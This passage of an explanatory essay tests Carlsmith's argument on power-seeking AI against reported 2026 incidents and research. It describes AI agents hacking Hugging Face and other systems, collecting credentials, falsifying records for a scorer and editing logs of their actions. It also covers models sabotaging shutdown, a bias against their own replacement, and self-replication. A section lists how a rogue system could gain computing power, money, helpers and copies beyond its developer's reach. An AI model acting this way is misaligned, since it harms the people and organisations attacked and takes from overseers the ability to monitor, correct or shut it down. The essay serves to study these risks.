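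There is also no sign that the agents wanted to keep what they gained after the tests ended. OpenAI did find that some agents stopped thinking about their own tasks and collected access, information and credentials for the group, which is power-seeking of a sort that nobody intended. But activity on Hugging Face had dropped sharply by the morning of 12 July, a week before OpenAI started to shut the tests down. The investigators attribute the drop to the lack of useful results and to the fact that many agents' runs had ended by then, including those of the attack's central coordinators.

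The harm was also far below the trillion-dollar threshold in Carlsmith's fourth premise. Axios reported that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took complete control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. Strictly, the premise doesn't cover the incident, because OpenAI had not deployed the agents. It fits what Carlsmith calls "unintentional deployment", where a system its developers meant to contain escapes and gains real-world influence.

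The independent investigators could say what the agents did between 8 and 13 July and why. They did not examine the earlier training incidents, OpenAI's detection of the attack or the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. The account of who at OpenAI noticed what, and when, comes from OpenAI.

### Other incidents of 2026

Axios reported that Anthropic and Meta both said, in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, that their models had also hacked real-world systems during testing before release. Anthropic disclosed its cases on 30 July. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), the breaches took place during misconfigured evaluations that dated back to April. At least three months passed between the earliest breach and the disclosure, though Anthropic may have noticed the breaches much sooner than it disclosed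 them.

On 18 June, OpenAI's agents also gained access to a portal of Medicare, the US government's health insurance programme for older people. OpenAI knew about this in August but did not report it to the government until 10 September, twelve weeks after it happened, so part of the delay came after the company knew.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report* documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. Carlsmith expects a good number of warning shots, and this many known cases fits his expectation and Garfinkel's. Both would expect to see roughly this at this stage if progress is gradual and alignment is imperfect.

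These delays don't show how well people notice misbehaviour in general, because every one comes from an incident that someone eventually discovered. If an agent gained access to a system in June and nobody ever found out, the incident would appear in no list and add nothing to the average delay. There could be many such incidents or none, whether the known ones took nine days or several weeks to discover. The known delays do show that discovery can be slow even when the agents make little effort to hide from people.

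METR has asked companies to log incidents systematically and to have the most serious ones investigated, ideally by independent researchers, to establish what drove the behaviour and how training produced it. This would help prevent misreading, since a company that records only the security flaw an agent used will fix the flaw but not what led the agent to use it. It would help less with incidents that no one notices.

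### Reading what the models write

Much of what people know about the Hugging Face attack comes from the agents' chains of thought, the text a model writes to itself while it works on a task. The agents wrote frankly in this text. One wrote that attacking an outside company was "arguably unauthorized" and could be risky, then weighed this against its goal. Wijk and colleagues noted that the agents seemed uninterested in altering their chains of thought, although they were keen to change the records of their actions.

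If a model writes down its reasons in readable language, an overseer may be able to see a bad intention before the model acts on it. Carlsmith did not anticipate this advantage in 2021. He described AI systems whose workings were mostly opaque, so that developers could learn about them only by watching how they behaved. OpenAI says it is investing much more computing power in monitoring chains of thought so that it can step in sooner.

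The advantage of being able to read a model's chain of thought may not last. OpenAI reported reduced chain-of-thought monitorability in September 2026. Carlsmith's point about lies also applies to chains of thought, because training a model not to write down suspicious reasoning may stop the writing without removing the intention. A chain of thought with nothing suspicious in it would then be as hard to interpret as a test result with nothing suspicious in it.

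One of the three investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the Hugging Face attack was a major warning shot and "might be the last one we get". The incidents of 2026 have so far been numerous and fairly open, which is some evidence against warning shots having already begun to dwindle. But the agents at OpenAI had already learned to falsify records for a scorer, although they left their reasoning readable and it would have exposed them to anyone who read it. How much warning people get from later models depends largely on whether those models start trying to deceive human overseers as these agents deceived the scorer.

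## Why warnings might not lead to a coordinated response

Even if people catch an AI system seeking power and understand what they have seen, they still have to do something about it, and so does everyone else who can build a similar system. Carlsmith thinks it plausible that at some point nearly all reasonably careful developers will know that some highly capable AI agents would seek power in realistic circumstances, and that people will keep using those agents anyway.

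One reason is that attention and money may not solve a hard technical problem, especially if the first serious warning comes only months before much more capable systems arrive. Carlsmith would rather see warnings early, when the systems are easier to control and researchers have time to study them. A company can recall a product quickly without knowing how to build a safe replacement.

The other reason is that developers disagree about how much risk to take, and the careful ones can't make the rest wait.

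### Competition and the alignment tax

Companies already have strong reasons not to release dangerous products. Carlsmith cites the 737 MAX airliner crashes, which cost Boeing an estimated $20 billion directly and tens of billions more in cancelled orders. A developer that expected similar losses from an AI system would probably not release it.

A developer doesn't suffer all of the harm it risks. Carlsmith compares this to carbon emissions, where the emitter keeps the profit and everyone shares the damage. He notes that the comparison is imperfect because a severe enough AI failure could kill the people who released the system, along with their families. But any single release may add very little to that danger, so each developer can reasonably decide that its own release is worth the risk, while the small risks of many developers add up. Some people will also knowingly accept a chance of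 death for power, glory, a cause or a scientific discovery.

Once a few organisations can build APS systems, Carlsmith expects more and more organisations to be able to, unless people actively prevent it. Some will be overconfident, more focused on profit or beyond the reach of regulators. Suppose that 20 developers each release a powerful system. Nineteen are careful, and each has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, while the twentieth has a 20% chance. The chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is about 21.5%. If the nineteen careful developers made their systems perfectly safe, that chance would fall only to 20%.

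Careful developers may also become less careful. Alignment work takes time that could be spent making the next system more capable, so a company that would have waited if its lead were secure may cut its checks short to protect that lead. Its rivals then have the same reason to cut theirs, and each round of cuts puts more pressure on everyone to take risks or drop out.

Carlsmith illustrates the temptation to use power-seeking AI with an imaginary species of chimpanzee, bred by scientists to be much cleverer than people. The chimps will design vaccines, clean energy technology and election strategies for anyone who rewards them with food and entertainment, but they would seize power if they saw a way to get more of both. He thinks that people who knew this would still struggle to refuse the chimps' help in a pandemic, and that anyone who did refuse would lose elections and markets to those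 who accepted it.

The alignment tax is the extra cost or lost capability that comes from building a system safely. Suppose two companies have 100 units of computing power each. One spends 30 units on safety and the other spends five, so the careless company has 95 units left for making its systems more capable, over a third more than the careful company's 70. This puts the careful company at a commercial disadvantage. It can also make correction harder, because if the careless company's systems start to seek power, the people trying to stop them may have to rely on the careful company's weaker systems.

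Competition would discourage caution less if researchers found alignment methods that put developers at almost no disadvantage, or if all developers had to take the same precautions. Carlsmith points out that drug companies compete hard and gain a lot from being first, yet they don't race to the bottom on safety, possibly because markets, regulators and courts enforce high enough standards. The most responsible AI developers may also have more money and talent. Carlsmith considers it an empirical question whether AI will follow the same course, and thinks abstract models of races can't settle it.

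### The climate comparison

Carlsmith gives climate change as an example of a warning that people failed to act on adequately. The first calculations of the greenhouse effect date from 1896. The issue began to get attention at the highest levels of national and international government in the late 1960s, and a scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s. More than 30 years later, when Carlsmith wrote, the problem was unsolved and getting worse. He blames this partly on the number of actors involved, some of whom deny or play down clear evidence, and partly on the incentives of those in a position to do the harm.

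Carlsmith admits that AI differs from climate change in many ways. Harm from AI systems may be immediate, direct and easy to trace, though it doesn't have to be. The harm from the Hugging Face attack was all three, because the company could point to a particular intrusion and OpenAI could trace it to its own agents. Nobody can trace a flood to a particular coal plant in this way. This is a reason to expect a faster response to AI incidents than to greenhouse gases.

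But the comparison works better for some AI failures than others. If many systems each gained a little influence over companies, markets and governments, no single event would alarm people and no single developer would be clearly to blame. Carlsmith's fifth premise covers this kind of slow loss of control as well as a sudden attack.

### When people have held back

Carlsmith also makes the opposite case, that an incident can start what he calls a corrective feedback loop, in which companies recall products, legislatures pass laws, governments sign agreements and developers change their practices. He can imagine a failure frightening enough to bring about a worldwide ban on some kinds of automated system, even if such a ban had previously seemed impossible.

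Several technologies have spread less than a simple look at the incentives would suggest. Nuclear accidents contributed to a large reduction in the use of nuclear power in countries such as the United States. Carlsmith expects that in 1950 he would have predicted more nuclear-armed countries and more use of nuclear weapons by 2021 than there had been. People have avoided human cloning and some kinds of genetic engineering mainly for ethical reasons, not because the technology was too hard. He tentatively adds chemical weapons, which armies seem to have used less in combat in the Second World War than in the First.

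Limiting nuclear power, human cloning and nuclear weapons required very different amounts of cooperation. A country can close its own nuclear power stations whatever its neighbours do, and the main drawback is more expensive or dirtier electricity. Few people stood to gain much money or power from human cloning. Nuclear weapons are closer to AI, because a state that gives them up may be vulnerable to one that doesn't. Governments have still limited their spread, although nine states have them. But bombs require rare materials and large plants that other states can look for, and companies don't sell them to millions of customers.

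The nuclear power case has another weakness as a precedent. Carlsmith thinks the retreat from nuclear power, driven by public alarm, was plausibly harmful on balance. An equally strong reaction to AI could also be misdirected. For instance, chatbots might be banned in schools while companies went on training more capable agents.

Carlsmith thinks corrective feedback loops might well be enough to prevent a catastrophe, but he sees several ways they could fail. Capabilities may rise too fast for laws and practices to keep up, particularly if AI systems do more and more of the work of AI research. Even if progress is gradual, failures may visibly keep getting worse because nobody has found a competitive way to align the most capable systems. He expects that an adequate response would have to make alignment easier, reduce the rewards for deploying risky systems, or reduce the number of actors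 able to deploy them, and withdrawing a single faulty model would not do any of these.

### The exchange between Soares and Carlsmith

Soares has much less faith in feedback loops. In his review, he described Covid-19 as a "10 trillion dollar warning shot about pandemics." He considered whether the world would respond by conclusively ending gain-of-function research everywhere, or by building and maintaining the machinery to develop and distribute vaccines quickly, and bet that it would not come close to doing either.

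Gain-of-function research alters infectious agents to make them more harmful, more transmissible or able to infect new hosts, often to predict how they might evolve. Soares chose it because he thought it should be easy to ban, as the benefits were very dubious, the risks were huge and only a handful of academics were in favour. If civilisation can't ban that, he argued, there is little reason to expect it to hold back AI, which brings people large and visible benefits and has enormous business interests behind it. He expected people to squander any AI warning shot, and researchers to say that the system had made its mistake only because it was too stupid.

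Carlsmith replied to Soares that he found the example of Covid-19 fairly compelling. But he called the reactions to two much smaller nuclear disasters an instructive data point. These were the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in the United States and the 1986 explosion at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine.

He then described a worse failure, in which a rogue AI system crashes the financial system and attacks everyone with biological weapons, but kills 50 million people instead of the whole population. People regain control only through extreme measures, such as turning off the entire internet and destroying large numbers of computers. Carlsmith thought that this would greatly weaken the business interests and research habits behind AI. He could readily imagine research bans, intense international coordination and countries threatening to bomb any nation that built a large enough computing cluster.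 He didn't expect people to conclude that they should simply make the system smarter.

Soares agreed that this particular scenario might change things, but he predicted it would never happen, because he thinks very few systems would be able to do that much damage yet be too weak to disempower humanity.

The nuclear accidents are a better answer to Soares than the imagined attack, because they actually happened and set back a large industry despite doing far less damage than a pandemic. Elsewhere in the exchange, Carlsmith suggested that some of what looks like incompetence can help with AI, since people often distrust strange new technology and overreact to small incidents.

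Covid-19 was also an ambiguous warning about gain-of-function research. Scientists still dispute whether the pandemic began in a laboratory or with infected animals, whereas a nuclear reactor clearly caused the Chernobyl disaster. A weak response to that warning is therefore less damning than a weak response to a clear one would be. AI developers may face both clear and ambiguous warnings, because an AI agent that breaks into a company leaves more obvious evidence than one that subtly misleads its users.

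### How the gain-of-function bet has fared

The US government did little at first. In *Headwinds and harm*, an essay for the campaign group Biosafety Now, Wain-Hobson traces the controversy to experiments on bird flu in 2011. He writes that Covid-19 greatly increased concern, because people feared the virus had escaped from a laboratory, but that little happened in the United States until the Biden administration produced a fairly weak policy in 2024. According to the magazine Reason (2025), the Trump administration suspended that policy in January 2025, before it took effect.

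President Trump then went further than his predecessor. In May 2025 he signed Executive Order 14292, which directed agencies to end funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries such as China and to suspend existing experiments until a permanent policy was ready. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* records that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much US medical research, stopped accepting new applications for such work within days.

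The permanent version, the US government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), followed in July 2026. It prohibits federal funding for research intended to produce, or at substantial risk of producing, any of seven outcomes that could seriously harm society, including making a pathogen spread more easily, resist treatment or infect new hosts. Researchers who fail to recognise and report such work may lose their grants and become ineligible for federal life sciences funding for up to five years. Cobb (2026) explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that the earlier rules relied on a limited list of regulated pathogens, while the new ones are based on the potential consequences of the research.

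This falls well short of stopping the research worldwide:

- **Private money.** The policy covers federally funded work. Institutions that receive no federal money need not follow it, though the government strongly encourages them to adopt similar checks. A footnote acknowledges that stopping all such research by US organisations would require a new statute.
- **Other countries.** The United States won't pay for this work abroad, but it only "encourages" other countries to stop their own.
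- **Borderline research.** Scientists may still get funding for work that could potentially become dangerous, if an independent panel concludes that it doesn't meet the definition.

The pause on borderline projects is also temporary. Under the NIH's notice to researchers, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), flagged projects stay paused until the agency has written its guidance and the review panel exists. The suspension then lifts and the projects go to review. CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious disease centre, gave mid-November as the implementation date in *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, in line with the 120 days in the NIH notice. But the policy itself allows agencies 180 days to write their guidance, which runs into January 2027.

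Soares has therefore won the bet as he worded it, since no one has stopped the research conclusively or worldwide. "Not even close" has become less accurate, because a government that had funded the work now refuses to pay for the most dangerous part of it, and other rules make the rest harder to fund. But these changes took more than six years from the start of the pandemic, and a later president could reverse them as easily as Trump set aside the 2024 policy.

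Critics also dispute Soares's premise that the research has little value. The American Society for Microbiology said that shutting down the kinds of research the policy covers would hinder the country's response to outbreaks (reported by CIDRAP). Scientists have long argued that such studies guide vaccine development (Infection Control Today, 2026). But Wain-Hobson challenges them to name one diagnostic, drug or vaccine that came from the dangerous kind. If the critics are right even in part, the lack of a total ban reflects a real disagreement about risks and benefits as well as a failure to learn. The same would be true of AI, whose benefits are much easier to see.

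The US government made this progress mainly by withholding its own money, which would do little to restrain frontier AI companies. Anthropic, for example, raised $81.3 billion from investors when it listed its shares in November 2026, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Restraining such a company would take a law, and the gain-of-function policy still lacks one for private research.

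### Companies that stopped on their own

The AI incidents of summer 2026 were the first real test of these arguments, though they were far smaller than the disasters that Carlsmith and Soares had discussed. The companies responsible did respond. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety, and later said the pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage, according to the Chinese financial news outlet Yicai (*两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发*, 2026). The same month, OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had not reliably kept within its authorised limits in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

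Anthropic later put off pre-training its next model until at least January to deal with safety and security concerns, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) in Axios. Pre-training is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model learns its basic abilities from a large body of data. UA.News put the delay at six weeks or more and reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had denied that any safety incident caused it. Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from building capabilities to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others. Amodei said the delay would last longer if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January.

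These actions count against Soares's prediction that a warning shot would probably not even weaken the push to continue. But they were the easier kind of correction, because each company was dealing with its own systems. OpenAI didn't need anyone's permission to stop training a model when its own tests revealed problems, and its rivals remained free to continue.

The pauses were also limited. Amodei acknowledged that Anthropic's smaller-scale internal research would continue and make up some of the lost time. It is also unclear how much the delay cost. UA.News's *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*, a more detailed Chinese edition of the article, reported that Anthropic's shares rose 16% on the day of the announcement, though a broker's favourable rating and the company's addition to a major share index came the same day. It also quoted the Semafor editor Reed Albergotti, who thinks a slowdown would help the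 labs financially because each new generation of models costs far more than the last.

If Albergotti is right, voluntary pauses are weaker evidence of self-sacrifice but easier to repeat. Carlsmith worries about what happens when caution requires a large sacrifice, and a company that paused without making one hasn't yet faced that choice.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the revised policy, it would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor (Semafor, 2026, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*). This is very close to the behaviour Carlsmith predicted, since it makes a company's caution depend on its position in the race. He would also recognise the reasoning that if Anthropic stopped while a less careful company continued, the less careful company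 might end up with the most capable systems.

### Holding back together

In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, the technology columnist M. G. Siegler (2026) compared the mood among AI companies in August 2026 to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake. But he pointed out that the companies had no formal agreement to slow down. Racing drivers obey the flag because officials penalise anyone who doesn't, so no one loses a place by being careful. AI companies had no such officials. Siegler noted two proposals that might supply them: a White House plan to vet the most advanced models before their wide release, and a standards body to test models across the industry, which Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed and other AI leaders had endorsed.

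Amodei took up the phrase "pace the frontier" in an essay on 12 September. UA.News reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed with him almost at once and that Elon Musk also expressed support. In a second essay on 30 November, Amodei argued that only a law could ensure that everyone complied. His proposals include independent audits, a regulator with the power to block dangerous models, and limits on how quickly a company may use a new model to build the next one, such as a wait of about 60 to 90 days if the new model is significantly more capable.

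Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied the same day by proposing a ceiling on how far AI systems may exceed human intelligence, to be raised as safety methods improved. They also wanted common rules for the industry, because otherwise careful companies would lose to competitors that ignored the risks. Carlsmith had made the same argument in 2021. The head of a leading AI company now makes it publicly, which is evidence that the problem is real and that the people competing to build AI understand it.

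Understanding it hasn't yet produced a binding rule, and there are several obstacles:

- **Competition law.** Rivals that simply agree to slow down together may be forming an illegal cartel. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be lawful.
- **Measurement.** OpenAI wants to track intelligence by how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that labs calculate this in different ways, which makes it hard to tell whether two companies are under the same ceiling.
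- **Enforcement.** Amodei asks Congress for a regulator with real powers. OpenAI's proposal doesn't specify what role the government would play or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.
- **Opposition.** Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagrees that the industry needs to slow down. His company earns its money from the building of AI infrastructure.

Critics also suspect the companies' motives. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of spreading fear to win rules that would protect it from competitors. The suspicion grew in October 2026, after a draft bill that Anthropic had promoted in Congress leaked. The economist Alex Tabarrok replied that companies usually capture regulation slowly and behind closed doors, and that business loses influence as an issue becomes politically important. If he is right, his point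 also weakens Soares's argument that enormous business interests would overpower any resistance, because a major AI incident would make AI more politically important.

The US government has so far preferred voluntary measures. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, outside auditors and board committees (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). It has no legal force, and a company could follow all of it without slowing down. Days earlier, Trump had said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, 2026, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue*). The agreement with China gives the two governments a way to tell each other about AI incidents. This could help them notice a dangerous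 system sooner, but it doesn't commit either of them to stop building one.

The incidents of 2026 led individual companies to act faster and at greater cost than Soares's view would suggest, but led to much less joint action than Carlsmith's more hopeful examples would suggest. Carlsmith's nuclear and cloning cases took years to develop, so the lack of a binding limit less than five months after the Hugging Face attack is weak evidence that one will never come. The lack of a limit matters more if AI systems improve quickly, because the companies' own pauses lasted weeks and a law or treaty could take years.

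## Why shutting a system down might be hard or too costly

Once people have noticed a dangerous AI system and decided to stop it, they still need a way to turn it off. This can be easy if the system runs only on its developer's computers. On 28 July 2026, staff at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, noticed unusual data transfers during a test of hacking skills. In 10 of the 122 runs, an AI agent had taken unauthorised action on the live internet against real people and organisations. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff contained the problem within about an hour of discovering it.

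The institute ran the agents itself, so its staff could stop them without anyone else's help. But the hour was measured from when staff discovered the activity, and stopping the agents did not undo what they had already done to other people.

Turning a system off becomes much harder if something else has gone wrong first:

- The system has copied itself onto computers that its developer doesn't control.
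- It has enough money or computing power of its own to keep running without its developer.
- People are helping it, because it pays, persuades or threatens them.
- People depend on it so much that they aren't willing to turn it off.

Dependence on an AI system can prevent its shutdown even if the off switch works. Suppose one system schedules the ships, lorries and warehouses that supply a country's food, and the people who used to do this work left long ago. The government could turn the system off in a second, but the shops might be empty a week later.

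The developer may also lack a single off switch, because the most capable AI systems run across many computers and turning off one server doesn't stop them. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), companies are therefore experimenting with layers of defences that detect suspicious behaviour, stop the agents and cut off the resources they need.

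### How a system could gain power, and what would limit it

Carlsmith lists eleven factors that would affect how much power a misaligned system could get. He wrote the list partly to show how many obstacles even a very capable system might face, and he warns that a real case would probably involve methods nobody has thought of. The factors fall roughly into five groups.

**Computing power.** More computing power would let a system run more copies of itself, run faster or train new AI systems. It could buy this power, rent it or steal it by hacking. But to hack successfully, it would have to get past the security of its time, which may be much better than today's. Computing power may also be in high demand, and the system would struggle to make its own chips in secret, because a chip factory costs billions of dollars.

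**Capability enhancement and technology development.** An APS system may be excellent at hacking but mediocre at biology. Even if it outperforms the best individual experts, it may not outperform a large organisation with good tools, including AI systems that do what people want. To improve itself, it would need data, computing power and trial and error, some of which can happen only as fast as real-world events allow. If its original training was very expensive, the next improvement could cost even more, although training may also become more efficient. Developing better weapons or chips could require laboratories, workers and physical experiments.

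A system could use money, human labour and social influence to make itself harder to shut down. It could steal, invest or sell services, then pay people to work for it, including people willing to break the law. It could also promise them wealth or health, deceive them or blackmail them. It could lobby for weaker monitoring, support a friendly politician or spread mistrust so that institutions respond badly. How much money it could get would depend on its starting position and its competitors. Relying on human helpers would also be a risk, since any of them could go to the police.

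**Physical control (automated infrastructure and destructive capacity).** A system could more easily take over a factory, drone fleet or power grid that runs without human workers, so this route depends on how much of the world people have automated. A system with weapons would have some advantages in a war. Biological weapons wouldn't harm it, it could keep backups, and its opponents might not know where to retaliate. But people have built the world's infrastructure mainly for their own use, and a system that wrecked the electricity supply could cut off its own power.

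**Coordination.** Copies of one system may share information and work together much better than groups of people do, and systems with different goals might cooperate against people. Carlsmith gives no specific limit on this coordination. But copies on different computers need some way to communicate, and people may be able to monitor it or cut it off. OpenAI briefly cut off such communication by accident when it rebuilt the service its agents were using as a message board.

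A system wouldn't need all eleven. Carlsmith says its main route to power could even be peaceful, such as selling useful goods and services. He also points out that developers might train a system out of directly harming people while leaving it willing to seek power in other ways.

These limits work partly by discouraging attempts to gain power that would probably fail. So a system that has never tried might start if automation or cheaper computing removed an obstacle.

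### Whether models resist being switched off

A system might try to stop people from turning it off even while it runs on its developer's computers. The AI safety group Palisade Research tested for this by giving models a series of maths problems and warning them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 model often sabotaged the shutdown mechanism so that it could finish the problems. It sometimes did this even when the researchers had told it to allow the shutdown.

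Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* argues that the models were unsure which of two instructions mattered more. The researchers built a similar test for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and ran each version 1,000 times. Gemini complied only if its next action would trigger the shutdown.

| What the researchers told Gemini | How often it complied |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about a shutdown | 7% |
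| A shutdown might come, and it must allow it | 84% |
| Allowing the shutdown takes priority over every other instruction | 100% |
| The same, but the shutdown will also wipe the model so that a newer one can replace it | 100% |
| Shut down after finishing the maths problems | 100% |

Gemini's 7% compliance rate doesn't mean that it fought the shutdown the other 93% of the time, because saving its work or handing in its answers early also counted as not complying. The clearer instructions also worked on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. Some resistance remained when Palisade clarified its own instructions, but the Google researchers found that Palisade's wording worked less well than theirs. In its written reasoning, Gemini sometimes suspected that the shutdown message was a trick or part of the puzzle.

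The researchers concluded that the test gives little evidence of a drive to survive, though they couldn't rule out a mild preference for survival. A commenter on their post replied that this missed the point, because models had worked out that a shutdown would stop them from finishing a task and had acted on that. The commenter expected such reasoning to grow stronger with more training on long tasks, and doubted that developers could keep adding an instruction for every harmful behaviour it led to. One of the researchers answered that avoiding a shutdown to finish a particular task is different from a general tendency towards self-preservation, for which the test gave no evidence.

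Carlsmith's argument requires agents to treat continued operation as useful for some other goal, but not to have a drive to survive. The models in these tests did treat it that way, but they accepted shutdown when clearly instructed to. That is reassuring about these 2025 models as long as people remember to give the instruction and the models put it ahead of their task. A system with the kind of misaligned objectives Carlsmith fears might not put the instruction first.

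A model could also argue against its own replacement. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test that gives a model the same performance figures in two roles, once as the system already in use and once as the newer system that might replace it. An unbiased model would recommend the same system both times. Biased models invented switching costs when they were the system in use, then dismissed those costs when they were the newer one. The bias was strongest when the two systems performed within 2% of each other. The models were only playing roles and had nothing to lose, but a company that asked a biased model whether to replace it could get an exaggerated estimate of what the change would cost.

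Developers may be able to reduce this tendency. *Survive at All Costs* (2026) describes simulations, including one in which a model manages a company's financial files while its survival is threatened. The researchers linked risky behaviour to a self-preservation trait they could adjust inside the model, and suggest the same method could help detect and prevent such behaviour. These results come from simulations and do not yet show that developers can make a deployed system safe to switch off.

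### Whether a system could copy itself elsewhere

Copying itself is the most direct way for a system to survive its developer's decision to turn it off. *RepliBench* describes the tasks UK AISI uses to test the skills involved, such as passing financial services' identity checks or buying computing power from a cloud provider. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the 20 groups of tasks. By summer 2025, two models succeeded over 60% of the time.

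AISI ran the tests in controlled environments and simulated outside services where it could. It judged that the models were unlikely to copy themselves successfully in the real world, where they would have to complete several steps in a row without anyone noticing. The models were better at getting money and computing power than at installing themselves on new machines and staying there. If a system had a 60% chance of completing each of four steps, it would have about a 13% chance of completing all four in a row. Its chance would be higher if it could try again after each failure, and lower if each failure alerted someone.

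UK AISI considers the tests better at ruling out danger than at proving it. A model that can't do the separate tasks probably can't copy itself, but one that can do them all may still fail to combine them. The institute had also seen no evidence of models trying to copy themselves without being asked.

In May 2026, Palisade published a test in which an agent had to break into another computer, install software, transfer a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and start a working copy, which could then attack the next computer. The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves* reported that the success rate of leading models rose from 6% to 81% in a year. In one run, an agent based on Qwen 3.6, a model whose weights anyone can download, left copies in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. As Euronews' *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate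 onto new machines* (2026) explained, shutting down one infected computer would not be enough once there were working copies elsewhere. People would have to find every copy, and the Qwen agent's copies fell under four different legal systems.

The tests were easier than a real escape would be. The researchers told the agents to copy themselves, told them which computers to attack, and left security flaws on those computers for them to find. Claude and GPT models can't access their own weights, so they installed Qwen's instead. To copy itself, such a model would first have to steal its weights from its developer, which the test did not cover. Palisade also simulated an outbreak in which Anthropic's Opus model made 13,000 copies in 12 hours. The simulation assumed an unlimited supply of vulnerable computers, and the researchers call the result an upper limit.

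Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, told *The Guardian* that the world was rapidly approaching the point where no one could shut down a rogue AI. The security expert Jamieson O'Reilly was less worried. In comments quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, he compared many of the test environments to "soft jelly". He also said that a model would have to send perhaps 100 gigabytes through a company's network each time it moved, which security staff would probably notice.

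O'Reilly describes defences that well-run companies have now, while Ladish predicts what more capable agents will do. Both could be right if agents learn to look for badly monitored places, though those places would also need powerful enough computers.

In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, experts were more concerned about criminals using self-replicating agents. Criminal use would also make correction harder, because a criminal who kept the files could restart the system after others had shut it down.

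Agents might also multiply without trying to escape. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) describes tests of more than 20 agents on realistic tasks. The researchers measured how often and how severely the agents copied themselves out of control, and found that this was common under operational pressure. An agent that makes too many copies of itself to get its work done isn't necessarily seeking power, but people would still have to find and stop the extra copies.

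### How people have removed malware

Some software that spreads by itself has been very hard to remove, even though people have had decades of practice. Conficker, a worm that attacked Windows computers, appeared in November 2008, a month after Microsoft released a fix for the main flaw it used, and still infected millions of machines. A group of companies and researchers blocked web addresses that its makers could have used to send it instructions. This made the worm much less dangerous, but it stayed on many computers for years because their owners never cleaned them.

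Emotet was a network of infected computers that criminals used to deliver other malware. Police in eight countries took control of its servers in January 2021, and in April the authorities used those servers to remove the Emotet malware from infected machines. By November it was spreading again.

Conficker could count as a success by Carlsmith's definition of correction, because defenders took away most of the worm's power even though many copies survived. Emotet shows that such a success can be temporary if someone still has the code and wants to use it. Success against a rogue AI model could also be temporary if a single copy of its weights survived.

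The comparison makes AI look too easy to remove in one respect. Once defenders worked out how Conficker looked for new instructions, they could get to the addresses first, and the worm couldn't switch to another method unless its makers devised one. A capable AI system could notice that its old method had failed and choose a new one itself.

In another respect, the comparison with malware makes AI seem harder to remove than it is. Malware is usually small and runs on ordinary computers, whereas a large model needs powerful graphics processors. These are expensive and mostly sit in data centres, whose owners may notice unexplained use. Defenders could search those data centres before ordinary computers.

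AI systems may become harder to shut down. In *Anthropic Warns AI Models Could Soon Self-Replicate 2026*, a post on his technology blog, Ganglani (2026) reports that Anthropic has warned that models could soon copy themselves onto small devices without a data centre. A model small enough for such a device would probably be less capable than the largest ones, so people might face either many weak copies that are hard to find or a few strong ones that are easier to find.

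### Shutting down the internet or destroying computers

If people couldn't find all the copies, Carlsmith says they might need an extreme technological "reset", such as shutting down the internet or destroying all existing computers. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, examined whether the United States could do something like this alone and at short notice. Vermeer considered three options for countering a system that had spread around the world and posed an imminent, catastrophic threat.

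One option for shutting down an AI system is to explode nuclear weapons at high altitude, creating electromagnetic pulses that can damage electronics on the ground. Each explosion would cover only about 100,000 square kilometres with a pulse near full strength, so it would take roughly 50 to 100 to cover the mainland United States and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. Ordinary buildings weaken the pulse, and those that house large computing centres might protect them well. The damage to power grids could harm people more than it hindered the AI system, and other nuclear powers might think they were under attack and retaliate.

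Shutting down the internet would slow the system's spread and make it harder for copies to coordinate. But engineers designed the internet to keep working when parts of it fail. Vermeer considered three ways to disrupt it:

- Stopping the flow of traffic between the largest networks would need the cooperation of operators in many countries.
- Disabling the system that translates website names into numerical addresses would be more practical, since US organisations run most of its central servers, but a capable AI system could use the numerical addresses directly.
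- Disconnecting the physical links would mean dealing with more than a thousand exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables, and would still leave satellites and private connections.

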